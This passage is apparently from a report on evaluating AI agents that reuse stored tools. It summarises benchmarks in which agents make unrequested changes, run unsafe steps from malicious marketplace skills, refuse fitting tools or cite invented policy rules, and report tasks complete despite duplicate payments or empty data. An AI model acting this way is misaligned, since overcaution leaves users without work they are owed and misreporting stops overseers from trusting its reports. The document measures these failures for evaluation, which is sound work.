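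Better models solve only part of the problem. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in 25,930 episodes and checked every result against a log of the changes made. When the strongest models were told to do everything exactly once, their duplicate rates varied widely with the fault.

| What happened to the request | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service acted, but its confirmation got lost | 0.5% |
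| The request was still on its way when the agent stopped waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

In the first case, the agent can look up whether the payment went through. In the second, checking doesn't help, because a delayed request looks the same as a lost one until it arrives. Any agent that eventually resends lost requests will therefore also resend some delayed ones, creating duplicates. Waiting is safe only if the office knows the longest possible delay. Offering keys for every change cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

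The 0.5% rate is consistent with the much higher rates in *UndoBench* because the software there repeated failed calls automatically, while Li's models could check first and had instructions to avoid repeats.

In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete, so the evaluator has to count duplicates from the service's records, not the agent's report. Li also counts a duplicate charge that the agent later refunded. The office should do the same, because the money left the account and the refund might have failed.

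### Changes nobody asked for

An agent may do what the user asked and also take actions the user didn't ask for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* measures this with SABench, a set of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In one task, the user asked only for a reply to a client's complaint, but four of the 11 models also added a comment to a linked support ticket.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a checker that needs no language model. Each task comes with a starting state, a list of permitted changes, and conditions for success. After a run, the checker does three things:

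1. It extracts every successful change from the log of tool calls, ignoring reads and failed calls.
2. It replays the changes in order on a copy of the starting state, and tests whether the resulting state meets the conditions for success.
3. It compares each change with the permitted list and flags any that aren't on it.

In the complaint example, the reply satisfies the second step and the ticket comment fails the third. Comparing only the states before and after would miss a forbidden change that the agent later reversed. The checker treats the changes as a set, so it doesn't count a second identical copy of a permitted change, such as a repeated payment, as a violation. An evaluator needs to count duplicates separately.

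Each of the 11 models attempted every task once, for 2,211 runs.

| Requests | Runs | Goal reached | Unauthorized change | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,211 | 89.2% | 15.2% | 11.4% |
| Clear | 1,716 | 86.1% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Ambiguous | 495 | 100% (by rule) | 38.8% | 38.8% |

The 11.4% should be interpreted with care because 192 of the 252 runs that reached the goal and made an unauthorized change came from ambiguous tasks. Such a task might ask the agent to forward Alice's email when two emails match. The agent should ask which one, so these tasks have no success conditions, and the checker counts the goal as reached whatever the agent does.

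On clear requests, 60 of the 1,477 successful runs (4.1%, 95% interval 2.2% to 6.4%) included an unauthorized change. This is the better estimate of how often a successful run includes a violation. Another 85 runs on clear requests made an unauthorized change and failed, and the success rate does not distinguish them from other failures.

Success rates are also a poor guide to which model is safer. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the goal almost equally often (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of runs, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4. On a harder subset of tasks, telling three of the models to ask before making certain changes reduced violations by 52% to 71%, but also lowered the share of goals reached by 13 to 17 percentage points.

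The list of permitted changes also depends on judgement. Three people reviewed 106 changes without seeing the checker's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the checker on 72. They would have allowed the other six, which the checker flagged, so the checker is somewhat strict. Counting only changes visible outside the organisation halves the overall rate to 7.6%.

SABench measures tool use in general and doesn't test reuse. Its agents have no library of stored tools and no memory of earlier sessions. A test of reuse would need to:

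- put tools and approvals in the library before the task begins, including some that the agent must not use on that task;
- record which stored tool, if any, made each change;
- run the same tasks with the library switched off, to show how many violations would have happened anyway.

### Risky skills from other people

A skill from a public marketplace can contain unsafe steps that its new owner never sees. Two benchmarks pair harmless requests with risky skills and measure how often agents carry out the unsafe steps.

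| Benchmark | Cases | Lowest unsafe rate | Highest unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSkillRisk | 263 | 17.1% (Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code) | 52.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI) |
| SkillSafetyBench | 155 | 15.5% (Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code) | 50.3% (GLM-5.1 in Codex) |

*OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 real marketplace skills, of which 139 are malicious in any setting and 124 can be safe with clear permission from the user. Every task has a safe way to finish. The paper distinguishes agents that miss the risk and go ahead, notice it but go ahead anyway, block it and abandon the task, block it and finish safely, or finish safely without warning the user. It counts abandoning the task as safe, but this is often a needless refusal.

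In *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the skills and supporting files for 47 tasks from SkillsBench. They report both task success and the unsafe rate, and neither predicts the other. GPT-5.5 in Codex had the highest task success, 42.6%, and an unsafe rate of 41.8%. MiniMax-2.7 in Codex succeeded on 17.4% of tasks but still acted unsafely in 33.5% of cases.

The harness affects how safely a model behaves, but the direction of the effect varies by benchmark. GLM-5.1 was much less safe in Codex than in Claude Code on SkillSafetyBench (50.3% versus 33.5%), but slightly safer in Codex on OpenSkillRisk (18.6% versus 20.9%). An owner therefore has to test the combination of model and harness that will run.

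Skills can also be safe individually but not together. If one skill reads private files and another sends data over the internet, an agent with both could send the files out. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,520 public skills with a tool called SkillReact. Of these, 651 passed an individual check, which gives 211,575 possible pairs. The scan flagged 22.25% of the pairs because their combined abilities matched at least one of ten risky patterns.

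Most of these flags are false alarms. Human reviewers checked a sample of 200 matches between a pair and a pattern. From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 18.2% of all matches are real risks (95% interval 11.3% to 27.4%). Their best guess is that about 4% of pairs are risky, assuming that when a pair matches several patterns, the matches are all real or all false.

An agent also won't necessarily misuse a risky pair of skills. When Wang and colleagues gave six models the same harmful request, the models complied in 11 of 18 trials with a risky pair installed and in 17 of 18 with no skills. Installed skills determine what an agent can do, but whether it uses them to cause harm depends heavily on the model and the request.

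### From hard cases to ordinary use

These unsafe rates are far higher than they would be in normal work, because the test uses skills and tasks chosen for their risk. Liu and colleagues filtered 175,891 skills down to 1,799 that looked risky, selected 263 of those, and wrote tasks to bring out each skill's risk. This is a good way to compare agents, because a random sample of skills would contain few dangerous ones.

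An owner can adjust for this by estimating how common the hard cases are. If 1% of the office's tasks used a skill like those in the benchmark, unsafe rates of 17% to 53% on those tasks would amount to 0.17% to 0.53% of all tasks. The 1% is an assumption, roughly the share of skills that passed the filter. The real share of tasks depends on which skills the office installs and how often it uses them.

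SABench's overall rate of unauthorized changes also depends on its mix of tasks, 22% of which are ambiguous. If only 5% were ambiguous and the rates for each kind of request stayed the same, the overall rate would fall from 15.2% to about 10%. Even 10% probably overestimates the rate in an ordinary office, because the clear tasks also contain deliberate traps.

### How severe each event is

The evaluator should sort unsafe events by severity, because an extra comment on a ticket and a leaked bank password each count as one event. The office could define three severity classes before the run.

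| Class | Example | Can the office undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The agent adds an unrequested comment to an internal record | Yes, easily |
| Serious | The agent pays a supplier twice | Usually, if the supplier returns the money |
| Grave | The agent sends suppliers' bank details to a stranger | No |

Published labels often don't measure the severity of what an agent did. SABench records whether outsiders could see an unauthorized change, and they could in 169 of the 337 runs that had one. That is useful, but visibility is different from severity, since deleting internal records can be worse than sending a stray email. Wang and colleagues label their patterns medium, high or critical based on what the combined skills could do, not on what any agent did.

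Averages hide rare, severe losses. Suppose four of the five unapproved payments in the ledger were for £250 each and the fifth was for £99,000. The average over 1,000 invoices is £100 per invoice, which sounds tolerable but matches none of the five payments. The office should report the largest single loss alongside the average.

Combining the classes into one score has a similar problem. Suppose one gate causes 20 minor events in 1,000 tasks, and another causes two minor events and one grave one. If a grave event counts as much as 10 minor ones, the second gate scores better, with 12 points against 20. If it counts as much as 100, the second gate scores far worse, with 102. Reporting the number of events in each class lets readers apply their own weights. (The staff time spent cleaning up after incidents is a separate cost.)

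### How little zero events prove

A test may also be too small to contain any grave events. If an agent causes an average of one grave event per 2,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 61% chance of containing none.

When a test finds no unsafe reuse, the office can still calculate an upper limit on the true rate. Suppose a new gate allows no unsafe reuse on the 100 invoices where the tool is forbidden. If the true rate on such invoices is *q* and the outcomes are independent, the chance of seeing no unsafe reuse is (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *q* is 2.95%, so the office can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3%. In general, this limit is close to 3 divided by the number of cases.

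If the office handles 12,000 invoices a year and a tenth of them are forbidden cases, a 2.95% rate would mean about 35 unapproved payments a year. Dividing by all 1,000 invoices in the test would lower the limit to 0.3% without adding any evidence.

Showing that unsafe reuse occurs in at most 0.1% of forbidden cases takes about 3,000 different cases with no unsafe reuse. *UndoBench* has enough trials, 3,028 without a duplicate, but they come from at most 12 workflows, each repeated many times. If all runs of a workflow turned out alike, the trials would count as closer to 12 cases than 3,028, and no unsafe reuse in 12 cases is compatible with a rate as high as 22%.

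The office can create more forbidden cases in a test copy of its payment system, where mistakes do no harm. It can also build the permission check into the payment tool, so that the tool rejects any payment without a matching approval. The office would then need to test that the check works and that the agent can't get around it, but it would no longer depend on the agent's judgement for every payment.

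## False refusal

A gate that blocks every stored tool prevents all wrong and unsafe reuse, but it also makes the library useless. The false refusal rate is the share of cases in which the agent declines a tool that fits the task and that it has permission to use. In the accounts office, 600 invoices met both conditions, and the agent declined the tool on 120 of them, a rate of 20%. Depending on what the agent does instead, a false refusal may do no harm, take a few minutes of someone's time or leave the task undone.

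### Three ways not to use a tool

Logs often record only that no tool call took place, which can mean three different things.

| What happened | In the invoice office | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| The gate or agent declined the stored tool and the agent did the work another way | The agent reads the date itself | False refusal if the tool fits and is permitted, otherwise a correct decline |
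| The agent declined the whole task | The agent replies that it cannot enter invoices | Task refusal |
| The agent tried to call the tool but produced no valid call | The agent writes the call as ordinary text, and the harness ignores it | Failed call |

Each of these needs a different fix. Loosening the gate helps with the first but doesn't help an agent that can't format a call. Zhang also distinguishes a search that returns candidates from one that returns nothing. If the search never returned the date reader, the agent couldn't have declined it, so the office should improve the tool's description or the search.

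Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, show how a benchmark can go wrong by merging these cases. They tested small open models on BFCL, a test of choosing and calling functions. BFCL includes 240 prompts for which none of the offered functions is suitable, so the model should decline. For these prompts, the scoring program counts any answer without a call in the expected format as a correct decline.

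Under this rule, Phi-4-mini got a perfect score for declining and zero on every category that needed a call, because the program could not read a call in any of its answers. Most of the answers were prose, typically with the call written as Python code. When Kovalenko and Redchych also accepted calls in other formats, they found that the model had attempted a call on 60% to 68% of the prompts that needed one. Its score for declining fell to 87.5%, so in 30 of the 240 cases BFCL had counted an attempted call as declining.

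### A model that learned to refuse

The same study shows that training can create false refusals. Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on about 21,000 examples of tool use, 15,001 of them from public collections. The table shows how many prompts each version of the model answered without calling a tool.

| Prompts | Correct behaviour | Original model | Trained on the public data | Trained after filtering out refusals | Trained with near-misses added |
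|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 with one suitable function | Call | 0 | 374 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 with several functions to choose from | Call | 2 | 186 | 2 | 1 |
| 240 with no suitable function | Decline | 213 | 230 | 180 | 215 |

In 255 of the 374 cases, the trained model said it had no access to the tool it had just been given. In most of the others, it worked out the answer in prose, which is closer to declining the tool and doing the work from scratch. About 780 of the public examples contained stock refusals, and about 16% of all the training examples began without a tool call. The researchers' test did not reveal the problem, because the model succeeded on over 99% of those tasks.

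The model in the third row was declining almost everything. An evaluator who tested only prompts with no suitable function would have seen 230 correct declines instead of 213 and preferred that model.

Filtering out the refusals fixed the tool calls, but correct declines fell to 180 because the filter also removed examples of sensible declines. Kovalenko and Redchych then added 1,500 near-misses, in which the offered tool is on the right topic but can't do the job. This restored correct declines to their original level with almost no false refusals. However, the model paid, cancelled or refunded without asking 64 times on a set of shopping tools it had never seen, up from 24 with the filtered data alone.

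A model can also appear safe because it does almost nothing. Falcon3-3B was trained with and without examples where the necessary tool was missing and the right answer was to decline. On the shopping tools, adding these examples reduced its calls from 6.2 per task to 0.01 and its success rate from 35.4% to 17.4%. The model trained with them made no safety violations. It still passed some tasks because a few of them require the agent to buy nothing.

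The tools in these tests were supplied in each prompt rather than retrieved from a library, and the largest model had 4 billion parameters. The study is good evidence that training data can teach a model to refuse tools, but its rates are weak evidence about larger agents with stored tools.

### Refusals that cite a rule nobody made

An agent's explanations are not a reliable way to sort its refusals. Suppose the office's approval lookup breaks and returns an empty list, and the agent replies that company policy prevents it from paying the invoice. The manager will think a permission rule is working, or is too strict, when the lookup is actually broken.

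In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) measured how often this happens by giving four models 30 routine business requests, such as looking up an account balance. Each request needed one of 12 simulated tools. Every tool reported no error but returned useless data: an empty list, a null value, an unexplained code or a nearly blank record. Nothing in the prompt or tool descriptions prohibited the lookups.

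| | Neutral prompt | Prompt with general safety wording |
|---|---|---|
| Runs scored | 396 | 380 |
| Refusals citing a non-existent rule | 1 (0.25%) | 15 (3.9%) |

The added wording told the agent to prioritise privacy and not to share restricted information. Nine of the 15 invented rules concerned medical records, and none concerned financial or stock data. The models seem to have applied this general instruction to particular records because the records sounded sensitive.

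Singh excluded 84 of the 480 runs with the neutral prompt, mostly because the agent got stuck in a retry loop. All but three of the excluded runs came from the two Llama models. With all 480 runs in the denominator, the rate with safety wording is 3.1%. The models are from the GPT-4o and Llama 3 generations, so newer models may behave differently.

Invented rules were also much rarer than answers that presented the useless data as a real result, for instance by reporting that an account had no transactions. With the neutral prompt, 56.6% of scored answers did this. Some of those answers are only ambiguous, because the category is broad, but it is still a larger problem than invented rules.

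The agent did call the stored tool in these cases, so the office should count them as tool failures, based on what the tool returned, rather than as false refusals. Singh suggests flagging any run where a tool returns no usable data and the answer contains words such as "privacy" or "not authorized". This check raised no false alarms on the neutral runs, but it missed the one invented rule among them, which used different wording.

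### Labelling the chances to reuse

An agent that falsely refuses a suitable tool and then does the work from scratch may leave only a correct invoice. The evaluator can then recognise the false refusal only if a label shows whether the tool suited the task.

Audits of reused tools can't find false refusals because they cover only invoices where the agent used a tool. The office needs a second random sample from the 470 invoices where the agent didn't. If a clerk checks 60 of these and finds that the tool fitted and was permitted on 15, the estimate is 25% of 470, or about 118 false refusals, with a 95% interval of roughly 74 to 175.

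Evaluators can make the labels in several ways, each with its own weakness:

- **A person reads the task and the tool.** This works before the run, but people can disagree about borderline cases.
- **Someone runs the tool on the task and checks the result.** This is more objective, but a bad tool can pass by luck, as the date reader does on an American invoice dated 5 May.
- **The evaluator builds tasks with a known answer.** For example, removing the only suitable tool from a task makes declining correct.

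Kovalenko and Redchych made their near-misses in the third way. They took 6,000 public requests and replaced each request's tools with one to three others on similar topics. One of these might still fulfill the request, so they kept only the 3,831 requests on which the original model declined to call any tool. This method is quick, but the labels reproduce the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly declined a usable tool, training on the example encourages false refusal. If it wrongly called an unusable one, the filter removes a hard and useful example.

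Disputed labels affect both error rates. In the earlier example, clerks could not agree whether the tool fitted 30 of the 300 invoices labelled "does not fit". The agent had reused the tool on 6 of them and declined it on 24. The false refusal rate could be as high as 23.1% (144 of 624 invoices) if the tool fitted those 24 but not the 6, or as low as 19.8% (120 of 606) if it fitted only the 6.

Evaluators can also use labels to check whether a gate responds to fit. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) compared how often models loaded a skill when the search results included the one labelled correct and when they did not. Some models loaded almost everything and others almost nothing. Most open models loaded skills about as often in either case. GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 distinguished the two cases better, but far from perfectly. A model that loads everything has no false refusals,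 but it judges fit no better than one that loads nothing. In the ledger, the agent used the tool on 80% of invoices where the tool fitted and was permitted, and on 15% of invoices where it did not fit, so its gate does respond to fit.

### How much good reuse a strict gate gives up

Shah's strict cache, GroundedCache, is a clear example of a gate that avoids errors mostly by refusing. It returns a stored answer only if the answer passes four tests:

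- The new question is close in meaning to the old one.
- The documents found for the new question overlap enough with those found for the old one.
- The passages they share have not changed version.
- At least 60% of the content words in the stored answer appear in the documents found for the new question.

If any test fails, the language model writes a new answer. Shah used six kinds of traffic, with 200 queries each, to compare this cache with a plain one that checks only how similar the questions are. The table gives shares of all queries for HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several documents.

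| Traffic | Plain cache: answered from store | Of which wrong | Of which right | Strict cache: answered from store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeats | 41% | 15.5% | 25.5% | 4% |
| Paraphrases | 40% | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Near-misses: similar wording, different source documents | 62% | 0% | 62% | 4% |
| Repeats after numbers in the documents changed | 62% | 35% | 27% | 0.5% |
| Many questions about one long document | 41% | 15% | 26% | 6% |
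| Questions on a small, fixed set of documents | 41% | 15% | 26% | 6% |

The strict cache missed about 21.5 points of correct reuse on exact repeats, or 84% of what was available. None of its stored answers was wrong on any kind of traffic, but there were very few of them. Shah notes that zero errors in nine stored answers is compatible with an error rate as high as 34%.

The near-miss row is hard to believe. Shah designed these questions so that a cache should reject the stored answer, yet the plain cache answered 62% of them from its store with no recorded errors. Missing reference answers would produce this result, because the scoring can mark an answer wrong only by comparing it with a reference. Shah doesn't explain the row, so it is not evidence that the plain cache handles near-misses well. The last two rows are almost the same as the first.

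Shah reports wrong stored answers both as a share of all queries and as a share of the stored answers returned. On exact repeats in mtRAG, a set of multi-turn conversations, the strict cache cut wrong stored answers from 26% to 10% of all queries, but only from 88% to 87% of the stored answers returned. On this traffic, the strict cache made fewer errors because it returned stored answers less often.

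When a question is repeated exactly and the documents haven't changed, a stored answer that is wrong now was already wrong when the model first gave it, so reuse didn't cause the error. If the cache refuses to return that answer, the same model may well make the same mistake again. Neither of Shah's rates would count the new error, because both cover only stored answers, and Shah doesn't report how accurate the new answers were. The strict cache's zero therefore doesn't show that users got fewer wrong answers, since a cache that never returned anything would also score zero.

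Shah attributes most of the lost reuse to the version test and suggests that changing how that test handles answer wording would recover it. Average prompt lengths, however, suggest that the word test is the main cause. A cache sends no prompt to the language model when it answers from its store, so the average prompt length shows how often it used the store.

| Cache | Prompt tokens per query | Answered from store |
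|---|---|---|
| Plain | 138 | 48% |
| Strict without the word test | 161 | about 39% (implied) |
| Strict without the version test | 252 | under 5% (implied) |
| Strict, all four tests | 253 | 4% |

The implied shares assume that a new answer needs about 264 prompt tokens in every version. That figure comes from the strict cache and correctly predicts the plain cache's 138 tokens. Removing the word test therefore restores most of the reuse, but it raises the share of queries that get a wrong stored answer from zero to 12.5%. The test is crude, as Shah acknowledges, because it rejects a correct answer that puts the evidence in different words. A better gate would need to test meaning, as the optional language-model check that Shah describes does.

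The refusals also removed nearly all the time saved by caching. The median time per query was 1.05 seconds with the strict cache, compared with 1.09 with no cache and 0.56 with the plain cache.

### When declining costs nothing

A false refusal can be harmless, or even save money, if the agent does just as well without the tool. Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* using SkillApt, a gate that learns from runs with and without each skill. They used 20 written skills for logic problems and medical calculations. For each skill, GPT-5.6 Terra did 12 tasks both with and without it.

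When a new task arrives, SkillApt finds up to five of those 12 tasks with the most similar wording and computes a score:

*p* = (0.5 + Σ *wy*) / (1 + Σ *w*)

Here *w* is how similar an old task is to the new one. *y* is 1 if the agent got the old task right only with the skill, 0 if only without it, and ½ if the skill made no difference to correctness. SkillApt loads the skill if *p* is above 0.5, and doesn't load it if there is no evidence. Old tasks with *y* = ½ move *p* towards 0.5 but never past it, so the skill loads only if the weighted gains exceed the weighted harms.

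Guo and colleagues compared three gates on 160 new tasks.

| Gate | Skill loaded | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always decline | 0 | 131 (81.9%) |
| A language model judges from the task and skill text | 158 | 146 (91.3%) |
| SkillApt | 42 | 146 (91.3%) |

SkillApt matched the language model's score while loading a skill about a quarter as often. The totals were equal because SkillApt failed to load the skill on three tasks where it would have helped, but also left it out on three where it would have done harm.

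The label alone determines whether SkillApt has a high or low false refusal rate. The benchmark matched a relevant skill to each task.

| Label for a task where the skill should load | Tasks | SkillApt declined | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill is relevant | 160 | 118 | 74% |
| The skill gives a right answer that the agent otherwise misses, or equal correctness at lower cost | 25 | 10 | 40% |
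| The skill gives a right answer that the agent otherwise misses | 18 | 3 | 17% |

A skill can be relevant to a task and still fail to solve it, so using relevance as the label can overcount false refusals. SkillApt declined to load a skill on 118 tasks. On 99 of them, loading it would have left correctness unchanged and only increased the cost, but labeling by relevance would have counted all 99 as false refusals.

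The benefit labels have weaknesses too. Each comes from one run with the skill and one without, so some of the 18 gains may be luck. The labels also depend on the model. When Guo and colleagues repeated 80 of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the label for whether the skill helped changed on 17. The office should therefore count false refusals by fit, and measure benefit separately to work out how much benefit was lost through those refusals.

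The tasks where loading a skill matters can be concentrated in a few skills. SkillApt got 15 more right answers than always declining did, all from five of the 20 skills. On one medical calculation, always declining got one of eight answers right, while SkillApt got six. For 12 of the other skills, SkillApt never loaded the skill and the agent still got at least seven of eight answers right.

A second test, with 12 other skills and 240 tasks, had similar results. SkillApt loaded a skill on 31% of tasks and got 87.1% right, while the language-model gate loaded one on 95% and got 84.2% right. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. On the medical tasks in this test, the skills lowered the agent's score from 73 to 63 correct answers out of 80. SkillApt had little evidence about these skills, so it declined by default to load them and avoided this drop.

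All the skills in these tests were text instructions for tasks that the model could often do without them. The results don't apply to a tool such as the payment service, which the agent can't replace with its own reasoning.

### What a false refusal costs

The price of a false refusal is the difference between what the fallback achieved and what the stored tool would have achieved:

price = *V* × (*s*ₜ − *s*ᶠ) + (*c*ᶠ − *c*ₜ)

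Here *V* is the value of a useful success, *s*ₜ and *s*ᶠ are the chances of a useful success with the tool and with the fallback, and *c*ₜ and *c*ᶠ are their costs, including computing and staff time. If the fallback works as well as the tool and costs less, the price is negative and the refusal saved money.

| Fallback after the refusal | What the refusal costs |
|---|---|
| Fresh work, right result | The extra computing and delay, which can be less than zero |
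| Fresh work, wrong result | The lost success and any cost of correcting it |
| Handover to a person | Staff time and delay |
| Giving up | The value of the whole task |

The ledger doesn't record how the 120 false refusals ended. Suppose the agent got 96 of those invoices right by working from scratch, handed over 16 and failed on 8. When it did reuse a fitting tool, it succeeded on 456 of 480 invoices, or 95%. At that rate, reusing the tool on the 120 invoices would have produced 114 useful successes, 18 more than working from scratch, and raised the useful success rate from 78.5% to 80.3%.

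The 95% may be too high, because the gate may have declined the tool on the most unusual layouts. If the tool would have succeeded on only 85% of the 120 invoices, the refusals led to six fewer successes. The office can estimate the actual rate by running the tool on a random sample of the declined invoices in a test copy. If the agent had got all 120 right by fresh work, the refusals would have affected only the running costs.

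The same false refusal rate can therefore do much more harm with one tool than with another. If the gate blocks the date reader, the agent can usually read the date itself. If it blocks an approved payment, a person has to make it, and the supplier may wait days. The office should report false refusals separately for each tool and fallback, and weigh their consequences against those of wrong reuse when deciding how strict each gate should be.

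## Latency and compute

A stored tool should save work and time. An evaluator can measure the saving in at least six ways. A library can improve one measure while making another worse, so it is best to record all six for every assigned task, including failures.

| Measure | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|
| Tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) | Their price and speed, which depend on caching |
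| Model calls | How much text each call processes |
| Tool calls | How many smaller steps each call runs |
| Processor time | Waiting for people, networks and outside services |
| Money | How long the work took |
| Elapsed time | How much work ran in parallel |

### Why no measure can replace the others

Token counts are a poor guide to cost because an agent resends its history with every model call, and providers discount text they have recently processed. According to *Keeping the Cache Warm Pays* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek charge a tenth of the normal input price for these cached tokens, and Google charges about a quarter. At a tenth of the price, a request with 90,000 cached tokens and 10,000 new ones costs as much as a request with 19,000 new tokens.

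The caching discount can change which system is cheaper. In a test in *Parsing the Stream* (2026), an agent that kept its full history cost $2.03 without caching, and one that used a curated version cost $0.74. With caching, the full-history agent cost less than $0.50 and the curated one $0.66. Rebuilding the start of the prompt for each call produced no cache hits, so a library that puts different tool descriptions at the start of each prompt could also lose the discount.

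Caching also reduces latency. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) gives the example of a turn in the middle of a coding session, with about 21,600 tokens of context. Processing the input takes about 2 seconds if it isn't cached and 0.15 seconds if it is.

Call counts can understate the work an agent does. A skill that reads an invoice's date, looks up the supplier and checks the total may appear in the log as one call, although it runs at least three steps. Zhang recommends reporting the resources such a skill uses internally and the number of actions it bundles.

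Running steps in parallel can reduce elapsed time without reducing the work done. For example, three independent 10-second checks take 30 seconds in sequence but 10 seconds in parallel. Cutting work, however, may save little time. Heng (2026), in *LazyAgent*, tested a system that runs only the steps a request needs. In a simulation, the requested output arrived 42% sooner with one worker but only 19% sooner with 16, presumably because the extra workers could do the unnecessary steps alongside the necessary ones.

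Processor time and elapsed time can rank two options in opposite orders. In Heng's hypothetical example, a software release is due in five days. Approving it by outside review takes 28 seconds of processor time but 21 days of waiting, while running the full test suite takes 203 seconds of processor time and two days. A system that minimises processor time would choose the review and miss the deadline.

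### Cost per useful success

Cost per useful success is everything the office spends on the agent, divided by the number of useful successes:

cost per useful success = (*F* + *R*) / *S*

Here *F* is the cost of building the library, *R* is the cost of running every assigned task, including the gate, the checks and the failed runs, and *S* is the number of useful successes.

Suppose the office spent $60 building its library. An invoice costs $0.10 if the agent reuses a tool and $0.40 if it declines the tool, whatever the outcome, and the gate costs almost nothing. With the ledger's 530 reuses and 470 declines, the total is $53 + $188 + $60 = $301. Dividing by 785 useful successes gives $0.38 each. (This leaves out the clerks' time.)

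Without a library, the agent would do all 1,000 invoices from scratch for $400. If 70% succeeded, as with the invoices done from scratch in the ledger, the office would get 700 useful successes at $0.57 each. But in the ledger, the gate chose which invoices the agent did from scratch, so 70% is only a guess at the success rate for all 1,000. If 740 succeeded, as assumed earlier, each success would cost $0.54.

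A common mistake is to average the cost of only the successful tasks. In the ledger, this gives an average of $0.23, because it leaves out the cost of the library and the $63.80 spent on invoices that did not end in useful success.

An agent can also lower its cost per useful success by skipping hard tasks. If it processed only the 530 invoices where it reused a tool and skipped the rest at no cost, each useful success would cost $0.25, but there would be only 456 of them. The evaluator should therefore report the number of useful successes next to the cost of each.

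### When a library pays for itself

The idea of spreading the cost of making a tool over its later uses goes back to LATM in 2023. If fresh work costs *c*ᶠ and a reuse costs *c*ₜ, then *r* reuses save *r* × (*c*ᶠ − *c*ₜ). The library has paid for itself when this saving equals *F*:

*r* = *F* / (*c*ᶠ − *c*ₜ) = 60 / (0.40 − 0.10) = 200 reuses

The agent reuses a tool on 53% of invoices, so it reaches 200 reuses after about 377 invoices.

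This assumes that every reuse replaces fresh work. If the agent has to redo a wrong reuse from scratch, the office pays $0.50 for both attempts and loses $0.10 instead of saving $0.30. At the ledger's rate of 45 wrong reuses in 530, the average saving falls to about $0.27 and the break-even point rises to 226 reuses.

The gate's cost matters more because the office pays it on every invoice. Reuse saves an average of $0.159 per invoice (53% of $0.30). A gate that costs $0.02 per invoice raises the break-even point from 377 to about 432 invoices. If the gate costs more than $0.159 per invoice, the library never breaks even.

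The library breaks even sooner if it also raises the success rate. If useful success is 78.5% with the library and 70% without it, the library lowers the cost per useful success after about 290 invoices, which include about 150 reuses.

The office should also calculate the break-even point for each tool. In a library of 12 tools that cost $5 each, a tool needs 17 reuses to recover its own cost. But agents write many tools that they never use again. If only six of the 12 are reused, those six need an average of 33 reuses each to pay for all 12. A change in tax rules or invoice layouts can also make a tool useless before it has paid for itself.

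Once the library exists, the $60 is already spent and shouldn't affect whether to keep using it. Another 1,000 similar invoices would cost $241, or $0.31 per useful success. This lower figure excludes the cost of building the library, so it shouldn't be used to decide whether to build a similar one elsewhere.

### Waiting times

A median can be misleading when some tasks are fast and others slow. Suppose an invoice takes 5 seconds with a reused tool and 60 seconds without one. Since the agent reuses a tool on 53% of invoices, the median is 5 seconds, although the mean is 31 seconds and nearly half the invoices take a minute. If the reuse rate fell to 49%, the median would jump to 60 seconds, while the mean would rise by only about 2 seconds.

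The evaluator should also report upper percentiles. The 95th percentile is the time within which 95% of tasks finish. The evaluator should also include the time lost when the agent redoes a wrong reuse. The table shows what happens if the agent redoes all 45 wrong reuses from scratch, either immediately or three days later, after a supplier complains.

| What the evaluator counts | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
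|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempts only | 5 seconds | 31 seconds | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Wrong reuses redone at once | 60 seconds | 34 seconds | 60 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Wrong reuses redone after three days | 60 seconds | 3.2 hours | 60 seconds | 3 days |

The median jumps from 5 to 60 seconds in the second row because only 485 of the 1,000 invoices are finished in 5 seconds. In the third row, the 95th percentile doesn't reflect the three-day delays because they affect only 4.5% of invoices. The 99th percentile does, but in a run of this size it depends on only the ten slowest invoices, so the office needs a large sample to measure it well.

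Failed tasks can distort latency figures, because an agent that gives up after two seconds looks fast, and leaving out timeouts removes some of the longest waits. The evaluator should report times for all assigned tasks and, separately, for useful successes. A strict gate can also cancel the time that reuse saves, as GroundedCache's frequent refusals did.

### A plain agent with the same budget

A library uses computation that the agent could have spent on the task itself. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, tested whether it is worth it for agents that operate websites. They compared a plain agent with three that learn as they go:

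- **AWM** (Agent Workflow Memory) writes workflows in plain language.
- **ASI** (Agent Skill Induction) writes Python functions.
- **ReasoningBank** stores lessons from successes and failures.

The learning agents could take 10 steps per task. The plain agent could take 15, and the extra steps were meant to use roughly as many tokens as the others spent on learning. A simple rule removed duplicate text from the pages the plain agent read. The table shows average success rates and tokens per task on 655 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites. Each agent ran the tasks three times.

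| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Tokens | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Tokens | Qwen 3.6-27B: success | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 15 steps | 44.8% | 73,600 | 32.7% | 90,200 | 42.1% | 95,500 |
| AWM | 39.3% | 99,300 | 27.0% | 88,500 | 38.0% | 115,000 |
| ASI | 41.0% | 107,300 | 29.0% | 99,800 | 40.2% | 125,800 |
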